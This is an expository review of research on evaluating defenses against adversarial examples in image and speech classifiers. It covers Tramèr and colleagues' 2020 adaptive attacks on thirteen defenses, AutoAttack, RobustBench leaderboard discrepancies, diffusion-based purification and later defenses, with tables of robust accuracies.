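In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defenses. All were weaker than claimed, and most gave little or no protection, even though defenders had started testing their work with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. According to the paper, hardly any defenders tried one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

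"Nearly all" is an overstatement even for the group's own sample. The group reports that the papers on at least four of the thirteen defenses had no adaptive test. The other defenses are puzzling because their inventors had tried to design an attack against their own defense and had failed.

### How the group chose the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two defenses relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the group kept only one. It published the results for every defense it selected, so it did not leave out any that held up.

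All thirteen defenses failed, but the group did not choose them at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. The group picked one defense because it masked gradients on purpose, and another because it protected speech recognition instead of image classification. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one reviewer pointed out that the sample also contains few variants of adversarial training, the approach that had held up best before. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) records early concerns about the choice of defenses, although the reviewers eventually agreed to accept the paper. The results still show that very different kinds of defense had failed and that peer review had not caught the problem.

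### The thirteen results

Unless the table says otherwise, the percentages are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes of about 8/255.

| Defense | Idea | Original result | Result of the new attack | Main flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keep only the largest outputs of each layer | 13.1%, or 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%, or 0.16% | Relied on useless gradients and weak transfer attacks |
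| The Odds are Odd | Reject images whose logits shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Attacks made images with unusual logits |
| Generative classifiers | Score how well each class explains the image | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 1% | Attack aimed at too many parts at once |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compress the image before classifying it | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | Median of 14.8 changed pixels needed, against 15 with no defense | Attack ignored the compression |
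| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Pull each class towards a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% | Loss unsuited to the logits |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine networks that answer different yes-no questions | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 | Attack stopped too early |
| EMPIR | Let networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% | No attack designed for the ensemble |
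| Temporal dependency | Compare transcripts of part and all of a recording | Some attacks failed even with no limit | All attacks succeeded | Probably a faulty attack |
| Mixup inference | Blend the image with others | About 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% with no defense | Averaged failed perturbations |
| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 35%, or 50% with adversarial training | 15%, or 32% | Ignored randomness when computing gradients |
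| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one detector per class | 30% and 55% for two versions | 11% and 37% | Loss rewarded failed attacks |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Reject images that noise or an attack affects abnormally | Attacks succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time at ε = 0.1 | 0%, with no attacks detected | Loss with four competing parts |

A defense therefore counts as broken if its accuracy under attack fell far below the claimed figure, even if it stayed above 0%. The aim was to find out whether each original test had been good enough, and a large drop showed that it had not.

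Tramèr and colleagues summarise their approach in seven themes:

1. Keep the attack as simple as possible, and add a component only when a simpler attack fails.
2. Attack the whole defense, including any step that processes the image first.
3. If the defense has many parts, find the one or two that matter.
4. Choose an objective that is easy to pursue, such as a particular wrong label.
5. Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack.
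6. Run the search for long enough, and try other search methods.
7. If the defense includes adversarial training, use a strong attack in the training too.

### A network built to have no useful gradient

Most earlier defenses that masked gradients did so by accident. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients deliberately, asking whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated".

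An ordinary network sets a layer's negative outputs to zero, while a k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, outputs of 5, 3.01, 3 and 1 become 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the middle two values into 3 and 3.01, the result is 5, 0, 3.01 and 0. The next layer then receives a very different input and may keep different outputs too, so the effect can grow from layer to layer. The logits therefore jump repeatedly as the image changes smoothly.

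In the strongest version, each layer kept a tenth of its outputs. With ordinary training, this network had 13.1% accuracy under the best of several attacks, compared with 0.0% for the usual design. Xiao and colleagues report that adversarial training raised these accuracies to 50.7% and 43.6%, though Tramèr and colleagues quote the first as 50.0%. Xiao and colleagues knew about BPDA but could not think of a smooth replacement for the step that picks the k largest outputs. They argued that even if one existed, its errors would add up across the layers and defeat any attack that estimated the gradient.

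They also checked for one warning sign of masked gradients, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Perturbations transferred from a separately trained copy of the network did worse than direct attacks, so the sign was absent. But this was a weak check, because transfer attacks often fail even against undefended networks. They reported no black-box attacks that query the defended network itself, and they ran the gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts.

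When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the next highest. As the pixels changed by up to 0.1% of their range, the gap repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new value. A gradient describes the slope between two jumps, so it gives almost no information about where the loss is higher a little farther away.

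At each step of PGD, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope of the loss around the image, using 20,000 copies with random noise added (standard deviation 8/255). Averaging over this neighbourhood shows the overall slope, much as comparing the heights of two points several stairs apart shows which way a staircase climbs, even though each stair is flat. Over 100 steps, the attack used two million noisy copies of each image. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

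The paper is not quite clear about how the group computed this average. The text describes finite differences, which compare the loss at different points, but the formula averages the gradients at the noisy copies. Finite differences fit the explanation better, because a gradient at a noisy copy still doesn't account for the jumps.

### Copying the logits of a real image

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a detector based on how an image's logits react to noise. Let y be the class that the network predicts and i any other class. The lead of y over i is

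leadᵢ(x) = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

and the detector measures how much of this lead disappears, on average, when it adds random noise to the image:

dropᵢ(x) = leadᵢ(x) − average over noise of leadᵢ(x + noise)

It rejects the image if the drop is above a threshold for any class i. The paper reports that this caught 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 while rejecting fewer than 1% of unaltered images.

The following numbers are invented, but they show why standard attacks fail here. Suppose the threshold is 2.

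| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Smallest perturbation that works | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| PGD averaged over the noise | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack minimizes the perturbation, so it stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back. PGD keeps raising the loss and ends with an abnormally large lead for the wrong class. The defense's inventors had also tried PGD with EOT, which averages the gradient over random noise. This makes the image more stable under noise, but PGD still maximizes the lead.

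An image gets past the detector if its lead and its stability are both similar to those of an unaltered photograph. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an unaltered image x_t of another class and used PGD to copy its logits:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

This logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise, and so needs more computation, caught 10%. Each kind of noise adds a test that could reject an unaltered image, so every test has to be more lenient to keep false alarms at the same rate. When the group added EOT to logit matching, detection fell to 0%, which is lower than the rate at which the detector rejects unaltered images. The paper's claimed detection rate for this setting was 71.4%.

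Both the failed attack and the successful one used EOT, so the difference came from the objective. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) independently presents a very similar attack. With the threshold set to reject 1% of unaltered images, the detector caught 38.2% of Carlini and Wagner examples in one setting but only 0.1% of examples with copied logits. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of unaltered images, these figures rose to 55.4% and 0.9%.

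Logit matching might not work if the classifier behind the detector is robust. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers struggled to make adversarially trained networks produce the logits of another image. They leave the combination of a detector and a robust classifier as an exercise for the reader.

Another of the thirteen, Turning a weakness into a strength, uses two tests. It rejects an image if noise changes the network's probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. An adversarial example that the network classifies very confidently passes the first test but fails the second, and one just across the decision boundary does the opposite. When the inventors attacked their own defense, they tried to pass both tests with a loss that added up four terms. Their version of PGD also scaled each step by the raw gradient instead of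 using only its sign. The gradient's size can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure, so many of the steps were far too short.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided the complicated loss. They made one very confident adversarial example with ordinary PGD and searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. If a point was stable but too far from the boundary, they moved closer, and if it was too close, they moved back. If a point failed both tests, they started again from a new adversarial example. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the defense detected none of the adversarial examples.

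### A calculation that should change nothing

The error-correcting code defense assigns each class a string of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. Suppose the code for cat is 0011 and the code for dog is 0101. If the four networks output 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the nearest code is the one for cat. An attacker has to fool several networks to move the output closer to another code, and the inventors hoped that networks with different tasks would not share weaknesses.

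They reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be the true robust accuracy, because with ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give all of them the same label, which is right for only one of the ten equally large classes, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The original paper had instead cited the fall in accuracy at larger ε as evidence against gradient masking.

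Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the source code. The program converted each network's output to a value between 0 and 1, took the logarithm, applied the softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. Mathematically, taking the exponential of a number and then the logarithm gives back the same number, but a computer rounds the exponential of a very negative number to 0, as in defensive distillation. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which leaves no useful gradient.

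The group removed the unstable conversions and attacked the networks' raw outputs with the logit loss of Carlini and Wagner, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, repeated each attack from five random starting points, and counted a success at any step instead of only the last. This allowed up to 4,500 steps per image, at 100 steps per run, and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

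The defense that rethinks softmax cross-entropy had a related problem. It trains a network to place each image near a fixed point for its class, and uses the negative distances to these points as logits. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, much like the enlarged logits of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant had defeated distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the softmax and changed each image to move its output directly towards the point of a wrong class, which lowered accuracy to under 0.5%. The paper on this defense contains a good deal of theory, but to attack it they only had to know how the trained network picks a label.

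### The part of a complex defense that matters

The generative classifier has many more parts. An ordinary classifier asks which label fits the image. This one takes each class in turn and measures how well the class explains the image:

1. One network summarises the image as a random list of numbers, assuming that the image belongs to the class.
2. A second network tries to rebuild the image from the list, and a third tries to recover the label.
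3. The program computes four terms: the error in the rebuilt image, the error in the label, and two that measure how probable the list is.
4. It repeats this for ten random lists and combines the results into the logit for the class.

A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. The inventors had attacked the whole defense at once and failed even with very large perturbations.

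Tramèr and colleagues first tried random perturbations, and after a few thousand attempts per image the MNIST version's accuracy fell below 50%. The real reason was the classifier's randomness rather than the perturbations. Its logits varied so much from run to run that it got even an unaltered digit wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could just submit the same digit repeatedly. At an error rate of 10%, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one mistake.

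The group wanted perturbations that worked reliably, so they compared the four terms across classes. Only the label error differed much between classes, so they ran PGD on that term alone. They used 100 random lists instead of ten to steady the gradient, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs, although they had not designed the attack to evade it.

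For CIFAR-10, they then found a simpler attack they had overlooked. The defense worked on features computed by VGG, an ordinary pre-trained network, rather than on the photograph itself. They altered the photograph until these features matched those of a real image from another class. Every later stage of the defense, including the detector, responded almost as it would to the real image. Tramèr and colleagues write in the full report that this attack always succeeded, while in the conference version they give the remaining accuracy as 1%. On MNIST, each altered digit fooled the defense about 90% of the time. When they fixed the defense's random choices, its accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, but the attack's success rate rose to 100%.

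### Consistent losses

Tramèr and colleagues found that in several of the original tests, the attack could raise the loss without getting any closer to fooling the defense. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an attack that finds the highest possible value may produce an image that doesn't fool the defense. This problem differs from masked gradients, which make a suitable loss hard to raise.

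The clearest example is asymmetrical adversarial training. One version combines an ordinary classifier with a detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", only the dog detector scores the image, and it rejects the image if the score is too low. The original attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the true class.

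Suppose the image shows a cat, the classifier now labels it "dog", and the threshold is 1. The dog detector's score is 0.2 and the truck detector's is 0.9. The attack can increase its loss by raising the truck score to 5, but the dog detector still rejects the image. The attack would have succeeded with a smaller loss if it had raised the dog score to 1.1 and left the truck score at 0.9.

The second version has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack again raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising every detector's score by the same amount, including the true class's, increases the loss without changing the label.

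Tramèr and colleagues fixed both problems by choosing the wrong label in advance. For a target class t, the attack on the first version is

maximize z_t − (highest other logit), until the lead reaches a small margin κ, then maximize h_t

where z are the classifier's logits and h_t is the score of the detector for t. They ran this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With thresholds that rejected 5% of unaltered images, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack on the second version reduced it from 55% to 37%.

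Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to withstand attack, because its design was simple and its inventors had tested it carefully. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they think their figures are close to the defense's true accuracy under attack.

Even cross-entropy is not always strictly consistent when the attacker will accept any wrong label. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the image is still classified correctly. If the true class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the image is misclassified. Carlini and Wagner's logit loss avoids this problem because it compares the true class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

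EMPIR classifies images by a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since an attacker needs to change only two of the three votes, but 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better one.

A nearly correct attack on the speech defense can fail because of a small detail. The defense transcribes the first part of a recording and rejects the recording if this transcript doesn't match the beginning of the full one. The attacker has to make the full recording produce a target sentence and the first part produce the beginning of that sentence. If the attack instead pushes the partial transcript towards the full recording's current transcript, this conflicts with the goal of producing the target sentence until the full transcript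 is right.

The original adaptive attack looked almost correct but sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. An attacker with no limit could drown out the recording, so the attack had to contain an error. The inventors had not released its code, and Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm the cause. Their own version always produced the target sentence and passed the detector. Its median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an attack on an undefended system.

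### Standard attacks used badly

Some of the defenses needed little more than careful use of standard attacks. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to be accurate but to spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes. Its inventors had tested it with many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages at ε = 0.01:

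| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Three times the step size | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack that moves along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeated runs of the second attack | 0% |

The original results contained a hint that the attacks had stopped too early. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8%.

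The sparse Fourier defense compresses an image and rebuilds it before classifying it. Its inventors tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Every part of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could run a standard attack through the whole system. Their median attack changed 14.8 pixels, about as many as it takes to fool an undefended classifier. The original claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels was already implausible, because other researchers had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently.

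Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images, using 60% input and 40% other image in each blend, then classifies the blends and averages the logits. The original adaptive attack made several perturbations separately and averaged them, but averaging perturbations that don't work is unlikely to produce one that does. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the blends' gradients at every step, which gives a direction that helps against many blends. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the inventors had reported for the same network without blending.

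### Why adversarial training sometimes became weaker

Defenders often add adversarial training to a new defense and expect the combination to be stronger than either part. For three of the thirteen, it was weaker than adversarial training alone:

| Defense combined with adversarial training | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | 43.6% |
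| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | Over 40% |
| Asymmetrical training, second version | 55% | 37% | Higher than 37% |

The likely cause is the same as with thermometer encoding in 2018, where the defense weakened the attack used in training. The network then trains on images hardly more difficult than noisy ones, without the perturbations that a better attack will find later. Training accuracy under attack may look excellent because it is measured with the same weak attack.

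ME-Net shows this in a milder form. During training, its inventors used PGD with BPDA but did not average the gradient over random pixel deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 deletions at each step, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%.

For asymmetrical training, the group suspects a problem with the training objective as well as the attack. Each detector learned to give low scores to altered images of other classes, but the training images of its own class were all unaltered, so training did not stop an attacker from lowering the true class's score. Training all the detectors on altered images might help, though Tramèr and colleagues did not test this.

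### What was left of the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defenses are worthless, and ME-Net is the best evidence for this caution. When they removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked only the classifier, they could not push its accuracy below 10%, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinarily trained network falls to 0%. Training on damaged and rebuilt images may therefore add a little real robustness, though much less than the original 35%.

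Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses before publication. Twelve of the teams confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply. The attacks used only existing techniques (BPDA, EOT, logit losses, feature matching and query attacks), so Tramèr and colleagues blame the way defenders had used them. For example, defenders often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an older defense, without changing it to fit their own. The group suspects that earlier papers encouraged this by presenting only the final, successful attack, so it also describes its first guesses and failed attempts.

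One reviewer considered the paper's lack of new techniques a weakness. Another, a security researcher, thought the paper was important but wanted a more exact threat model for each defense, because "white box" does not specify, for instance, whether an attacker also has the training data.

### Whether a program could design the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Rounding the score stops attacks that use the exact gradient, and a random defense can confuse attacks that rely on queries. A new defense that withstands a list of old attacks may therefore still be weak, so they recommend using such lists only as a first check.

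Tramèr and colleagues also compare their results with those of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, whose developers had tested four of the same defenses. On two of these, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defense completely. AutoAttack also cannot be used directly on detectors, where an attacker has to both get the wrong label and avoid rejection.

This is a good argument against relying on any fixed attack. It is a weaker argument against using a program that examines each defense and builds an attack for it, especially since the group built all thirteen attacks from known parts. A reviewer asked whether researchers could turn the failures into several automatic strategies, and why query attacks would not defeat all the defenses. Part of the answer to the second question is that query attacks do badly when the output is random. ME-Net had withstood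 two of them in its original tests.

Another reviewer asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a tailored attack, and the paper gives no number. Ensemble diversity did not, since longer runs and a second standard attack were enough. The error-correcting codes and the generative classifier are better evidence that tailoring was needed, because someone had to find the unstable logarithm in the code of the first and notice that VGG's features were the easiest target in the second. In its review of defenses, the 2026 paper *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* attributes the thirteen breaks to "similar adaptive strategies". The strategies do share themes, but Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single one would have broken all thirteen defenses.

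## How robustness claims are checked now

Tramèr and colleagues studied each of the thirteen defenses by hand. Few new defenses get that much attention, so researchers usually start with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) built it, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, because defenders kept overestimating the robustness of their own defenses by testing them with badly tuned versions of PGD. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

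### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which sets its own step size. Ordinary PGD can stall if its steps are too large or too small, and the right size differs from one network to another. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. At certain points, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

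One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the true class. If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 3, 1 and 0 and the picture shows a cat, the DLR is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) ≈ −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, leaves it at −0.67, although the same change can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. The DLR is also positive only when the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

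The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also for nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses only the network's scores, with no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. The figures are accuracies under each attack, at ε = 8/255 or 0.031:

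| Defense | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

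On the second network, the cross-entropy loss had almost no gradient, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. On the fourth network, FAB never succeeded, while Square Attack did best because it doesn't need gradients, which this defense is designed to make useless.

AutoAttack needs no tuning because Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same settings for all datasets, norms and networks. A defender therefore can't deliberately or accidentally choose a step size or loss that makes the attack fail.

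AutoAttack produced lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, all taken from recent papers. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The one exception had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and a published figure of 52.81%, which its inventors had obtained using 180 restarts of 200 steps each. One MNIST defense fell from 64.25% to 0%. Several networks reported to have record robustness turned out to be less robust than the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues.

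For classifiers with random components, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step. It leaves out FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. In seven of nine such tests, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

### Leaderboard entries that fell later

A fixed public attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. RobustBench therefore lists two figures for each network, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The two usually agree, but for some networks they don't:

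| Network | Under AutoAttack | Under the best attack | Original network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE defense | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 record network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |

All three defenses added a component to a network that was already robust. The neural-ODE defense adds a block whose output is the solution of a differential equation. Adversarial examples made with the APGD attack on the original network lowered accuracy by seven points when transferred to the defended one. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. APGD worked better against it when combined with BPDA.

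In each row, the final figure is lower than the original network's. All the figures are upper estimates, so they don't prove that the additions do harm, but they give no evidence that the additions help.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reached a similar result with the neural-ODE defense on a different base network. The defense's inventors had computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every step, but how precise the gradients are depends on the numerical solver. With these gradients, the defended network had 57.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Lee and Kim changed only the gradients, computing them directly through every step, accuracy under the same attack fell to 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the base network alone.

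The check with no limit on ε can expose such failures. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that, on small ResNet-20 networks that read ballots, every iterative attack that used cross-entropy, including APGD, failed to bring accuracy to 0% even when each pixel could take any value, and one left it at 16%. Testers should also not assume that a defense has useful gradients just because each of its parts is differentiable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in networks with no rounding, compression or similar step.

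### Purifying images with diffusion models

Diffusion models offered a new way to clean an image before classifying it. DiffPure, the method of *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to swamp a small perturbation.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise gradually, over many steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

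DiffPure must add enough noise to remove the perturbation without erasing the object. The classifier needs no adversarial training, so in principle the method doesn't depend on the norm or attack used in training. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, against an attack combining BPDA with averaged gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was at least 11.31 points higher than that of earlier purification methods.

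The gradient was again hard to compute, because backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps takes more memory than most researchers have. Many tests therefore relied on BPDA, and the DiffPure team used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a shorter denoising process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps and so needs less memory. They still tested the attack on the full defense.

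DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 then depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with averaged gradients, adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD with averaged gradients, shortened process | 46.84% |

AutoAttack fell almost 17 points short of Lee and Kim's PGD attack, even though AutoAttack had the better gradients. The PGD attack ran for 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack does badly against defenses that purify images with diffusion models: gradients vanish or explode over many steps, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the defenses are highly random.

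Two other defenses based on similar generative models lost even more accuracy. GDMP dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under the stronger attack, and ADP dropped from 66.91% to 33.48%. DISCO, which cleans images without a diffusion model, dropped from 47.18% to 0%. BPDA broke PixelDefend and thermometer encoding in 2018, but defenders who later treated it as the strongest available attack overestimated how robust their defenses were.

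*ADBM* (2024) still considered the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient and designed another attack. Under this attack, accuracy with 100 denoising steps was 45.83% for one way of removing the noise and 41.21% for another. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that earlier work had overestimated the gains.

Unlike most of the thirteen defenses, DiffPure has kept a good part of its robustness. Its accuracy under attack is somewhere in the low to middle forties, in percent, which is about what Mądry and colleagues achieved with PGD training, but DiffPure's classifier was not trained on adversarial examples. A better attack could lower the figure again, and each test of a stronger attack requires a lot of computation.

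### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to them and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a score, or logit, for every class. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores so that no layer or class dominates. It then takes the third-highest score for each class, so that wrongly high scores from one or two layers can't determine the answer.

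The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, measured with AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The researchers also ran an unbounded attack towards "cat", starting from a blank image, and cat-like shapes appeared. This often happens with robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its published code and first checked the original evaluation in two ways. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random noise. They also replaced the network's last layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example near every image, then ran the original attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded on only 60% of images.

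They then improved the attack in stages, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made for a copy that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a logit loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

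Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the perturbations strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. The resulting perturbations worked better against the full defense than ones made directly against it. They should have failed if CrossMax had been the source of real robustness, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient.

The figures are rough because they come from 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The cat-like shapes were real, but they did not mean that the classifier was robust. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses of 2020, had also produced recognisable shapes but was not very robust.

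The attackers had also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, each stage of the attack measured its perturbation from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so after several stages the total change could be ten times the limit. Fort found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues used one program to save the altered images and a separate one to check the size of the perturbations and run the original defense on the images. This takes little effort and would catch most errors of this kind, whether attackers or defenders make them.

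### A noise-and-filter defense from 2026

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, combine two old ideas with adversarial training. Their preprocessor adds random noise to the image, then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards those of similar colour. This smooths surfaces and keeps edges sharp. They argue that noise works against thin adversarial regions and filtering against those far from the original image, so combining them covers more cases.

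Their best network scored 74.32% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and used roughly a third of the training computation. But the standard version of AutoAttack isn't meant for defenses that use random noise. Under the version that averages gradients, the network scored 73.00%, which is below the record. Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 90.12% compared with 93.68%.

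The network's efficiency would still be impressive if its true robust accuracy were close to 73.00%. How much to trust that figure depends on how hard anyone has tried to break the network. Stalder and colleagues did design an attack for their defense. It ignores the noise and computes gradients on images that have only been filtered, on the grounds that the noise averages out to zero.

There are three reasons to doubt this attack. It ran for ten steps, compared with hundreds in the attacks on DiffPure and on the ensemble. The paper reports it for smaller networks, not for the one with the best score. Its reasoning also holds only if filtering a clean image gives the same result as averaging many filtered noisy copies. The two results probably differ considerably, because the bilateral filter chooses its weights by comparing colours, which the noise alters. The noise has a standard deviation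 of about 46 colour steps out of 255, while the later filters are sensitive to differences of about 13.

Their other tests support the same conclusion. On a small network without adversarial training, the best preprocessor kept 47.3% accuracy under ten steps of APGD, but 30.8% under 50 steps of PGD that averaged two gradients at each step. Two is very few compared with the 20 that Lee and Kim used, or the up to 100 that Zhang and colleagues needed to break the ensemble.

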